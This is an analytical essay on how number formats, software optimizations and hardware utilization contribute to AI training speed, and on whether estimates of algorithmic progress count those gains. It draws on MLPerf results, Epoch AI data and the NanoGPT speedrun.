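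These penalties are probably too high for current recipes. The experiments used simple integer rounding without small blocks, applied low precision only in the forward pass, and tested models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. DeepSeek's loss gap of under 0.25% suggests a much smaller penalty at 8 bits than the 17% in the table. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the law fits poorly at low precision and proposes one that treats exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size separately. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method and found that the optimum moved to about 4 bits.

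*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) divides the penalty into a reduction in the effective number of parameters, caused by rounding in the forward pass, and a reduction in the effective number of tokens, caused by rounding in the backward pass. For its MXFP4 method, the factors relative to FP8 are 0.64 for parameters and 0.94 for tokens. If the two exponents are again similar, the model learns about as much as an FP8 model would with 60% of the compute. The method was up to 1.8 times as fast as FP8, so the net gain is up to 1.8 × 0.60, or 1.08, and most of the speedup only offsets the loss from rounding. The speedup was measured on single transformer blocks on a gaming GPU, and a whole training run would probably gain less.

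Nvidia's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model allow another rough estimate. The model's loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. Training with MXFP4 took 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. At that rate, making up for a 1.5% gap would take about 60% more tokens, and a 0.4% gap about 13%. In MLPerf tests with Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia trained up to 1.4 times as fast with NVFP4 as it had with FP8 in the previous round, on the same type of GB200 system. That speedup would not make up for a 1.5% gap, but with a 0.4% gap, training would still be about 1.24 times as fast.

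The estimate relies on one model that had already trained on 125 tokens per parameter, and adding parameters might close the gap with less compute. Finishing the run in BF16 would also narrow it. Still, the estimate shows that a difference of one percentage point in loss can determine whether FP4 is better than FP8.

### Hardware or software?

It is reasonable to count low precision as a hardware gain. Software can round numbers to 4 bits on any chip, but training speeds up only if the chip has circuits for the format. Kumar and colleagues simulated low precision this way on H100s and saved no computation. Chip designers also decide how large the gain can be. The ratio of FP4 speed to BF16 speed is 1.5 times as high on the GB300 as on the GB200, and NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* lists the GB300's FP4 circuits among the reasons it trained up to 1.6 times as fast in MLPerf.

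But developers can own such chips for years without using the format. According to DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, yet no large open-source model had used it before DeepSeek-V3. A later version of *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier FP8 methods weren't stable enough to be economical, since otherwise DeepSeek wouldn't have needed to write its own kernels. (Companies that don't publish their methods may have solved the problem earlier.)

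The choice of method matters even more at 4 bits. In tests by Castro and colleagues, the best earlier 4-bit method had a data efficiency of 0.15, compared with 0.94 for theirs, so it needed about six times as many tokens as theirs for the same effect. They also note that a straightforward implementation of their method would have been slower than 16-bit training.

Some of the work of low-precision arithmetic has moved from software to hardware. DeepSeek applied its scale factors in software and asked chipmakers to build this step into the matrix circuits. Blackwell chips apply scale factors in those circuits, and each factor covers a smaller block of numbers than in DeepSeek's method.

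Both the circuits and the recipe are necessary, so how the credit is divided between them depends on the comparison. Nvidia's GB200 system trained Llama 3.1 405B up to 3.2 times as fast with FP4 as the same number of Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) did with FP8. Better recipes and other software sped up training on the GB200 by a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 2.3 for the new system. Someone who compares only the two generations would credit the whole 3.2-fold gain to hardware.

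The choice of peak has a similar effect on the compute identity. When the GPT-3 benchmark switches from BF16 to FP8 on the same H100s, the gain can appear in either of two places:

| Peak used for the FP8 run | Change in peak | Change in utilization | Change in delivered FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | × 2 | × 0.73 | × 1.46 |
| 16-bit | × 1 | × 1.46 | × 1.46 |

If utilization is measured against the 8-bit peak, the chips seem to have become twice as fast while engineers use them less efficiently. If it is measured against the 16-bit peak, the whole gain counts as better utilization. Either method gives the right total if the same peak is used throughout. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by the BF16 run's 54% utilization gives 1,069 TFLOP/s, 37% above the FP8 run's true speed. Multiplying the 16-bit peak by the FP8 run's 39.5% gives 391 TFLOP/s, half the true speed.

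Chips deliver more FLOP/s in a 4-bit run, but rounding means the run needs more FLOP to reach the same performance. This penalty counts as lower algorithmic efficiency, and an analyst who records only the extra FLOP/s will overestimate effective compute.

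## Gains on the same chips and gains between successive training runs

The combined effect of better kernels, parallelism and number formats depends on what an analyst compares. When the chips and model stay the same and only the software changes, well-tuned software has become roughly 1.3 to 2 times as fast within a year or two, and software that started out slow has become up to 10 times as fast. Across successive large training runs, each on the chips and at the scale of its time, utilization roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022 and has not risen since.

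### Newer software on the same chips

Patel and Nishball compared versions of Nvidia's public training software from January and December 2024, using the same model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on the same 128 H100s. MFU rose from 34% to 54% in BF16, which made training 57% faster. In FP8 it rose from 29.5% to 39.5% of the 8-bit peak, which made training 34% faster and cut the cost of training on a million tokens from 72 to 54 cents. The gains came partly from better fused kernels and from communication programs that take up less of each chip.

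The authors work for SemiAnalysis, an independent research firm, but the tests used Nvidia's scripts on Nvidia's own cluster. The results therefore show what the software can do on a well-run system, and many customers would get worse results.

Nvidia's own entries in the MLPerf benchmark give a second series for GPT-3 on H100s. Nvidia reported 797 TFLOP/s per GPU in November 2023, after a gain of about 10% in one round. In June 2024, Nvidia reported 904 TFLOP/s, 27% more than a year earlier. By November 2024, the total gain since June 2023 was 1.3 times, according to Nvidia, so the last round added little. The table sets these speeds beside those of the public software, converted from MFU:

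| Date | Nvidia's MLPerf entry, 512 H100s (TFLOP/s per GPU) | Public software in FP8, 128 H100s (TFLOP/s per GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | About 710 | |
| November 2023 | 797 | |
| January 2024 | | 584 |
| June 2024 | 904 | |
| November–December 2024 | About 925 | 782 |

In January 2024, the public software was slower than Nvidia's benchmark entry from seven months before. By December it had almost reached the benchmark speed of November 2023. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in cluster size and settings, but it suggests that much of the 34% gain came from techniques Nvidia's engineers already had, which spread to everyone else during the year. A large developer with its own performance engineers may have had some of these techniques earlier, in which case it would have gained less from the update.

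Some of the benchmark gain also came from tuning unrelated to the model. In June 2024, Nvidia shifted electrical power within each H100 from the cache to the processing units, which could then run at a higher clock speed. This change alone made training 4% faster.

Gains tend to be largest soon after engineers start working on a new chip or model. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, joined MLPerf in November 2023, and Nvidia's entries were up to 80% faster in the next round at the same cluster sizes. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, Nvidia reported gains of up to 2.1 times per chip in about a year. VentureBeat's *Nvidia and Intel show machine learning performance gains on latest MLPerf Training* later quoted an Nvidia representative as saying that software had more than doubled the A100's performance over a couple of years. The second year therefore seems to have added little, though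 the earlier figure is the best of several tests and the later one may be an average.

Patel and Nishball also found only a slight improvement for Llama 3 8B on H100s between November 2024 and April 2025. That model is small enough to need little communication between chips, so there was less to improve than with GPT-3. Their test therefore doesn't show that progress on larger models had stopped.

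### How a slow starting point inflates the gain

The newest series comes from Nvidia's tests of DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 chips. Besides the 27% gain in three months that Nvidia reported in June 2026, a later Nvidia post gives a gain of 1.5 times in six months for the same software, Megatron Core, and much larger ones for two other training programs:

| Software | Gain | Implied starting speed (TFLOP/s per GPU) | Final speed |
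|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | 1.5 times in six months | About 1,100 | 1,648 |
| TorchTitan | About 6 times | Not published | Not published |
| JAX | Nearly 10 times in six months | Slightly over 100 | 1,025 |

JAX, a programming library from Google, gained the most and still finished 38% slower than Megatron Core. It started at about 4% of the chip's 16-bit peak, roughly a tenth of the speed Megatron Core already reached on the same hardware. A developer who wanted to train a large model at that time would have used Megatron Core or spent a few weeks fixing JAX. People committed to JAX did benefit from the tenfold gain, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the largest training runs became. The same is probably true of TorchTitan's sixfold gain.

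Slow starting points can also make a new chip look better than it is. The same Nvidia post compares the GB300's 1,648 TFLOP/s with 606 on "earlier" GB200 results and describes the difference as about threefold in a single generation. But *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, from March 2026, has DeepSeek-V3 at 1,048 TFLOP/s on the GB200 and 1,233 on the GB300. If the settings are comparable, the 2.7-fold difference breaks down as follows:

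| Step | TFLOP/s per GPU | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Better software on the GB200 | 606 to 1,048 | 1.73 |
| GB200 to GB300, both in March 2026 | 1,048 to 1,233 | 1.18 |
| Better software on the GB300 | 1,233 to 1,648 | 1.34 |

Software accounts for a factor of about 2.3 and the new chip for less than 1.2.

Other large reported gains partly reflect changes unrelated to utilization. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* collects statements from the companies that took part in the 2026 round. AMD reports a 3.5-fold gain on one test, but it changed from an older chip to a newer one and from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. Hewlett Packard Enterprise cut the time for the Llama 3.1 405B test on a single GB300 rack from 475 minutes to 50. It kept the same hardware but shortened the warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, and used smaller batches. The test probably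 ran faster because the model needed far fewer tokens to reach the target, which would make this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, at least on this short test.

Summaries of MLPerf rounds often compare only the fastest entries. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* reports that the best time for one test improved 1.26-fold between two rounds in 2024. The winning entries may have used newer chips or more of them, so this figure can't be used to measure gains on the same hardware.

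Excluding these cases, the best-tuned software has typically become 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as the first well-optimized version on the same chip, and perhaps twice as fast as earlier versions. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Nvidia, directly or through its scripts.

### Utilization in successive large runs

The next table lists large runs and tests since 2019. Utilization is always relative to the 16-bit peak.

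| Year | Model | Chips | Format | Utilization | TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM, 8.3B (test) | 512 V100s | 16-bit | 23% | 30 |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540B | 6,144 TPU v4s | 16-bit | 46% | 127 |
| 2023 | LLaMA, 65B | 2,048 A100s | 16-bit | 49% | 154 |
| 2024 | MegaScale, 175B (test) | 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation | 16-bit | 55% | 172 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405B | About 16,000 H100s | 16-bit | 41% | 405 |
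| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, MoE | 2,048 H800s | Mostly 8-bit | 35% | 343 |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth, MoE | About 32,000 H100s | 8-bit | 39% | 390 |
| 2026 | Beam, MoE | 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | 21% | 473 |

Utilization doubled between Megatron-LM and PaLM. It then stayed between 35% and 55% for three years, with the highest figure coming from a test of a modified model. Beam's 21% is slightly below the first figure in the series. Over the same seven years, the speed each chip delivered rose about 16-fold, entirely because the chips' peak speed rose.

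The figures are less precise than they look. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* does not give a utilization figure, but it reports that training on a trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. At 6 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, each GPU achieved 343 TFLOP/s, or 35% of peak. Nvidia's speeds for the same model imply about 17% more FLOP per token, probably because its count includes attention and some additional layers. With that count, DeepSeek's utilization would be 41%.

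Miscounted FLOP can cause larger errors. Pedersen and colleagues found another case in which the software reported 24.5% MFU when counters in the chips measured 15.6%, a gap equal to nearly five years of growth at 10% a year.

The move to MoE models also makes recent utilization figures hard to compare with older ones, and the FLOP that Beam's design saves may justify its 21% utilization. But utilization in dense runs had already fallen below its earlier high. Llama 3.1 had lower utilization than PaLM, and it was trained on more than twice as many chips, each with more than three times the peak FLOP/s.

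Speed tests on Beam's generation of chips reach much higher figures than Beam's. Tao and colleagues got 38% of the 16-bit peak from 512 B300s with a 1.2-trillion-parameter MoE, even though the chips recalculated intermediate results in every layer. Nvidia's result for DeepSeek-V3 is 66%, or 73% with the slightly lower peak that Reflection AI uses for Beam. Both tests used at most 512 GPUs and 8-bit arithmetic, while Beam trained mainly in BF16. DeepSeek-V3 also does about 60% more arithmetic per token than Beam. Beam's larger cluster and sparser model therefore explain some of the gap, but Reflection AI may have been able to close some of it with more engineering.

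Companies choose whether to publish these figures, and those with poor results have less reason to. The most capable models of 2026 aren't in the table because no one has published their utilization.

### Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth

Epoch AI took a more systematic approach and fitted exponential trends to the factors behind the growth of training compute since 2018. It calculates each factor's contribution by dividing the logarithm of its annual growth by the sum of the logarithms for all factors. With utilization added, the median growth rates give these shares:

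| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 38% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 31% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 25% |
| Utilization | 1.1 times | 1.0–1.2 (90% interval) | 7% |

The published breakdown omits utilization. Its trend is small and based on only 22 models, and the uncertainty range for its share is 0% to 12%, so the data are consistent with no growth in utilization.

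Growth in utilization of 1.1 times a year compounds to about 1.8 times over six years, and the interval runs from no gain to a threefold gain. Even a threefold gain would be a minor part of the growth in total training compute, which rose 4.2 times a year in Epoch AI's data, or about 5,000 times over the same period.

The trend also depends heavily on which runs come first and last. Utilization grew by 9% a year from Megatron-LM's 23% in 2019 to Llama 4's 39% in 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate, but it fell from PaLM to Llama 4 and from Megatron-LM to Beam. A single rate of 1.1 times a year therefore describes the trend poorly. Utilization seems to have improved once, around 2020–2022, and then plateaued.

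Epoch AI's data offer a weak cross-check. If utilization had grown by 10% a year, total compute should have grown faster than the product of the other three factors. For models with data on all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, slightly more than total compute. The difference is not statistically significant, and 10% annual growth in utilization is right at the edge of the uncertainty range. But for any model whose compute Epoch AI estimated by assuming a typical utilization, total compute and the product would agree regardless of how well the chips really ran.

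### Twenty times or less than two

The two comparisons led to conflicting estimates in early 2026. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published an essay on the sources of progress in language models. In the first version, he estimated the gains from quantization (using fewer bits), parallelism, FlashAttention and similar work at up to 20 times. A commenter replied that published data contradicted this, listing utilization figures from Megatron-LM in 2019 to Llama 4 in 2025 that varied by less than a factor of two. The commenter also argued that most optimization only offsets the growing communication overhead in larger clusters.

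The commenter's factor is a little too low because the list started from Megatron-LM's 30% utilization on a single V100. Utilization rose by a factor of 2.4 from the 23% in Megatron-LM's 512-GPU test to MegaScale's 55%. An estimate of 20 is still unsupported, because no published series of large runs shows a gain anywhere near that.

The commenter also objected that speedups to separate parts of the work don't multiply. This is correct by Amdahl's law, so nobody can reach a factor of 20 by multiplying the headline gains of individual kernels.

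Byrnes accepted the data and rewrote the section. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) says that an outside observer would see a company's utilization stay at about the same level from year to year while its models grow. It compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. Byrnes keeps the figure of 20 times, but only for gains on a fixed set of chips, starting from a careless first implementation. If the comparison starts many months later, after engineers have made the easy improvements, Byrnes guesses a gain of about 3 times.

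These are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. His examples are FlashAttention's threefold speedup of some training setups and a 9% gain from installing a newer version of PyTorch in a contest to train a small model quickly. Nvidia's later results fit his revised account fairly well. JAX's tenfold gain shows that a slow enough baseline can produce gains this large. A 20-fold gain is possible only if the starting utilization is below 5%, and JAX started at about 4%. For software that was already good, Nvidia's gains of 1.3 to 1.6 times are lower than his guess of 3, although his figure may cover a longer period.

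Byrnes also gets a small figure when he compares two actual training runs. Nanochat, a recent model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and costs about 600 times less to train. He suggests that optimization of this kind contributed a factor of 2.5 to that reduction. Over seven years, that is about 1.14 times a year, which is within Epoch AI's range.

### How large gains can leave utilization unchanged

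Byrnes and the commenter were answering different questions, and a simple identity connects their answers. Suppose a developer moves from an old cluster to a new one and also updates the software. Then:

change between runs = share of utilization kept by the old software on the new cluster × same-hardware gain on the new cluster

If the old software would keep only a third of its utilization on the new cluster, a threefold gain from new software leaves utilization where it was. Two experiments from earlier sections measured all the terms:

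| Case | Old software, old setting | Old software, new setting | New software, new setting | Share kept | Same-hardware gain | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT-3-sized model, from 384 to 1,536 A100s | 46% | 14% | 45% | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.98 |
| FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-3, from A100 to H100 | 73% | 34% | 75% | 0.46 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The first row is Narayanan and colleagues' comparison of parallelism methods, and the second covers only the attention kernel. In both cases the new software ran two to three times as fast as the old on the same hardware, but utilization hardly changed.

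MLPerf contains a similar case on a single type of chip. In June 2023, Nvidia's largest GPT-3 entry took 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100s, or about 39,000 chip-minutes. A year later, its largest entry took 3.4 minutes on 11,616 H100s, which is also about 39,000 chip-minutes. On a fixed cluster of 512 GPUs, the software had become 27% faster over that year. At the largest scale, the whole improvement went into making up for a cluster more than three times the size. (Some of the extra cost may have come from larger batches, which can require more tokens, rather than from lower utilization.)

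Even with the newest systems, each chip contributes less when more are used. In the 2026 round, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times as fast, so each chip contributed 31% less, though CoreWeave describes the scaling as near-linear.

Moving to a new generation of chips can also lower utilization. Fernandez and colleagues measured a fall from 60% MFU on A100s to 41% on H100s, and software would have had to become nearly 1.5 times as fast on the H100 to undo it. If each of the three generation changes from the V100 to Blackwell had lowered utilization by the same proportion, engineers would have needed a combined gain of about 3 times to keep utilization level, before any allowance for larger clusters. This is only an illustration, since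 it extends one measurement to two other generation changes, but it suggests that the avoided loss since 2019 is more likely several-fold than 20-fold.

### Measuring the avoided loss

A better estimate would need the speed of old software on a new cluster, the middle term of the identity, which developers almost never publish. Measuring this speed wouldn't require a full training run, because utilization settles within a modest number of steps. At the $1.42 per GPU-hour that Patel and Nishball assume, half an hour on 16,000 H100s would cost about $11,000. Deciding what counts as the old software is harder than running the test.

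Some old programs don't run on new chips. FlashAttention-3, for example, uses matrix instructions that Blackwell lacks, so its speed there is zero and the gain from replacing it would be infinite. A sensible baseline must let engineers adapt the old code, and the measured gain then depends on how much they may change and how well they tune each version. A developer who spends months tuning the new software and a few hours tuning the old will find a large gain, for the same reason that JAX showed one.

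The test would have to use the same model and number format for both versions, or account for any difference in what the model learns from each token. Otherwise the utilization figure would include any gain or loss from a new architecture. The test would also have to measure goodput for both, since MFU leaves out the gains from better recovery software.

Even a perfect measurement of the two speeds would not establish the value of the new software, because that value depends on the best plan the developer had without it. In Narayanan and colleagues' comparison, the new software's gain was 3.2 times on 1,536 A100s. But a developer limited to the fully sharded method would have bought at most 768, where the gain was 1.7 times. A developer might also have chosen a smaller model, or one that needs less communication, and lost less than either figure implies. Outsiders would need to know a company's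 chip prices, deadlines and alternative designs to identify the best alternative plan.

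## Whether estimates of algorithmic progress include utilization

Three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress are similar. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance has halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, gives around 3 times a year.

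But as Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the three figures measure different things. Ho and colleagues measure the FLOP needed to train a model, Amodei the cost of training one, and Gundlach and colleagues the price of using one. Better utilization lowers costs and prices but doesn't change the number of FLOP needed. It can still affect estimates that aim to count only FLOP, because analysts sometimes have to estimate a model's FLOP from its chips and training time.

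### Estimates that count FLOP

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the training FLOP needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is about 1.7 times a year, and it is probably the source of the 1.68 that Amodei attributes to his team's 2020 paper. The estimate excludes utilization because it counts only operations. If every developer had doubled utilization over those seven years, training would have taken half as long, but the estimate would still have been 44-fold.

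The same is true of the estimate by Ho and colleagues. It draws on more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, tested on two standard collections of text. In a later post for Epoch AI, Ho explains that the analysis used each model's number of parameters and amount of training data, not its recorded compute. Neither depends on how fast the chips ran. The estimate is still very uncertain, with a 90% interval for the halving time that runs from 2 months (a gain of 64 times a year) to 22 months (1.5 times a year).

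Over the whole period, the estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues could trace a factor of 3,360 to individual innovations. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 to smaller changes. They suggest the remaining factor of 6.5 may come from data selection, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, or errors in their own extrapolation. Better utilization can't explain it, because the 22,000 doesn't include utilization. They note that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing FLOP counts, so it contributes nothing to either total.

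Utilization affects their estimate indirectly, because some innovations help more in larger runs. The total gain over LSTMs is about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so it grows by nearly 30% with each doubling of compute. If a developer doubles utilization and uses the extra FLOP for a run twice as large, the model's measured advantage over an LSTM grows by nearly 30%, although no algorithm has changed. Its advantage over another transformer would stay about the same.

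Controlled experiments give lower rates. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (September 2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with a representative recipe and text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among the innovations they tested, which gave a 7.9-fold gain together, compared with 21.7-fold when the separate gains were multiplied.

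Patel and Han calculate compute with the 6× rule, so a faster kernel can't affect their result. They argue that many model improvements, including FlashAttention, were valuable mainly because they made more compute usable, an effect their experiment doesn't measure. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also worked with small models and found a combined gain of up to 3.5 times from innovations that help at any scale.

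### FLOP calculated from chips and time

Some of the highest rates come from studies that compare released models. Ho's post for Epoch AI lists four such studies, which mostly cover pretraining: his own from 2024, Scher (2025), a 2025 study by another team that Ho led, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

| Study | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
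| Scher | 16 times (median), 20 times (overall judgment) | 2–200 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6 times | 2–50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), simpler regression | 20 times | 7–40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2–400 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 times | 2–40 |

Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training (the further training that follows pretraining), is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Estimates for post-training alone are even less certain. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year without explaining it. Another study's estimate of the gain from the first reasoning models is about 10 times, but that was a single improvement, not an annual rate.

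All of these studies except the 2024 paper need an estimate of each model's training compute. Epoch AI maintains a widely used database of such estimates and explains its methods in *Estimation*. If a developer publishes the compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. If it can't do that, it multiplies chip-time by peak throughput and utilization. When the developer hasn't published utilization, Epoch AI estimates it from similar models of the same period, usually at 30–50%.

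For example, OpenAI said that iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, and 30% utilization. Assuming 50% utilization would give 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

A wrong assumption about utilization appears as a change in algorithmic progress. If an analyst compares two models of equal performance:

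measured algorithmic gain = true gain × (true change in utilization / assumed change in utilization)

If utilization rises from 35% to 50% but the analyst assumes 35% for both runs, the algorithmic gain looks 1.43 times too large. The table shows this case and three others:

| True utilization | Assumed utilization | Error in the measured algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| 35%, then 50% | 35% for both | 1.43 times too high |
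| 35%, then 50% | 35%, then 50% | None |
| 40% for both | 30%, then 45% | 1.5 times too low |
| 46%, then 21% (PaLM and Beam) | 40% for both | 2.2 times too low |

Utilization in large runs has not risen since about 2022, so assuming constant utilization should cause little error in recent estimates of algorithmic progress. If there is an error, the estimates may well be too low, because some newer mixture-of-experts (MoE) models run at lower utilization.

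An analyst who knows only a run's start and end dates also has to allow for time lost to failures. For Beam, assuming 40% utilization over the whole 21.9 days would give 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the compute that went into the model. Analysts don't need to estimate Beam's compute this way because Reflection AI published its parameter and token counts, but they often have no better method for the most capable closed models. Epoch AI based its figure for GPT-4 on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and treats estimates of this kind as uncertain by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

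The number format can matter more than utilization. For the FP8 run in Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 benchmark, an analyst who wrongly assumed BF16 and 40% utilization would estimate about half the true speed. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week. Its developers didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

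These errors have a small effect on rates measured over many years. If true utilization always lies between 30% and 50%, the largest possible error in a comparison of two runs is a factor of 1.67. Spread over six years, that is a factor of 1.09 a year, while published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 20 times a year. Other uncertainties are far larger. Whitfill has argued that the 2024 paper's method could overstate annual growth by a factor of up to nine, because it assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time.

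The same error becomes much larger when an analyst converts progress over a short period to an annual rate. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies 5¹²-fold progress per year, which he calls dubious. If two models came out a month apart, underestimating the newer one's utilization by a factor of 1.43 multiplies the estimated annual rate by 73.

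### Estimates based on chip time and money

If an analyst measures chip-hours or dollars instead of FLOP, every gain in utilization counts as progress. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* (c. 2024) calculates progress both ways for the same model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on 10,000 V100s in 14.8 days. The essay estimates what training an equally capable model would take four years later, counting one H100-hour as 7.9 V100-hours because the H100's peak 16-bit throughput is 7.9 times as high.

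| What the author measures | Reduction in four years |
|---|---|
| FLOP | 170 times |
| Chip-hours, adjusted for peak speed | 414 times |

Utilization and shorter number formats account for the difference, a factor of about 2.4, or 1.25 times a year. This estimate is based on GPT-3 having reached 19.6% of peak and on an expectation that better parallelism and FlashAttention would allow about 2.5 times as much, with an 80% interval of 1.7 to 3.3.

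The essay describes a hypothetical training run. Its totals come from multiplying gains reported in papers, along with a guess of 3.5 times for OpenAI's unpublished methods. The utilization estimate is better supported than most of the others, because GPT-3's utilization is known and later runs did reach 40–55%. But GPT-3's utilization was unusually low even for its time, and an estimate that started from PaLM, which came two years later, would show almost no gain.

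Training costs also reflect utilization, because a run that uses its chips better needs fewer chip-hours. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate costs from chip-hours, chip prices and depreciation, plus energy. They found that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Training compute has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018 in Epoch AI's data, so developers got roughly 1.75 times as many FLOP per dollar each year. Cottier and colleagues assume that price-performance at 32-bit precision improves by a factor of 1.38 a year. The remaining factor of about 1.27 a year would combine the gains from shorter number formats, circuits designed for them, and utilization. This is only a rough check, because the two datasets cover different models and periods, but it shows that cost data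 alone can't separate gains in utilization from gains in chip design.

*The Price of Progress* estimates algorithmic progress from the price of running a model. As Byrnes quotes it, the paper includes only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divides the fall in prices by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a fall of about 3 times a year. This still includes any improvement in how fully providers use their chips when they serve users. It may also include the use of shorter number formats, if the hardware prices are for a fixed format.

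Byrnes thinks most of the fall comes from distillation, in which developers train small models on the output of large ones. As the large models improve, so do small models of a given size. One commenter replied that distillation should give only a single gain, because large and small models now improve at the same rate. Byrnes answered that a better large model lets a developer reach the old quality with a smaller distilled model. Either way, the figure of 3 times a year describes the cost of using models, and forecasters should not apply it to training.

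### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. Only time matters, so a faster kernel counts as much as a better learning algorithm that saves the same time. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or more than 6-fold per year.

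METR sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, modified techniques 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. These categories don't separate utilization from algorithms. The techniques taken directly include both FlashAttention-3, which does the same calculation faster, and changes to the model that help it learn from fewer tokens. Switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention patterns, made training 30% faster. Some of that speedup could come from better use of the chip and some from comparing fewer pairs of tokens.

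*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists engineering improvements separately from machine-learning ones. On the engineering side, a kernel for multiplying symmetric matrices saved 1 second, and resizing some parameters saved 1.5 seconds. On the machine-learning side, contributors gave each GPU text from at least 16 different documents per step, which made the updates less noisy.

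The starting speed sets a limit on how much of the speedup could have come from utilization. The first program trained a model with 124 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes. By the 6× rule, that is 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 35% of what eight H100s could deliver in BF16 in that time. Perfect utilization would have made it less than three times as fast. At least a factor of 11 must therefore have come from needing fewer FLOP. (The limit is looser if the newer programs use 8-bit arithmetic. If they used it for everything, the minimum would be about 5.)

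The result is different if the comparison starts in 2019, when OpenAI trained the original GPT-2. METR cites an estimate by Whitfill that the same hardware could train such a model 707 times as fast as with the original methods, including the gains from BF16 and FlashAttention. METR also reports Whitfill's estimate that FLOP efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to a factor of between 27 and 41 over seven years. Faster execution would have to account for the remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26.

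This is close to the 20 times that Byrnes suggests for a fixed set of chips and a careless first program. A program that does all its arithmetic in 32 bits can't use an H100's faster 16-bit circuits. If Whitfill's comparison starts from such a program, moving to BF16 alone may account for much of the factor. OpenAI never ran its 2019 program on H100s, so the 707 isn't a change between two real training runs.

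METR also cites an estimate by Hans Gundlach, who found a similar rate of improvement in FLOP efficiency but a fall in cost of only about 75-fold. The two researchers' totals differ almost tenfold, but they measure different things. Gundlach's is a fall in cost, which also depends on chip prices, while the other is a speedup on fixed hardware.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

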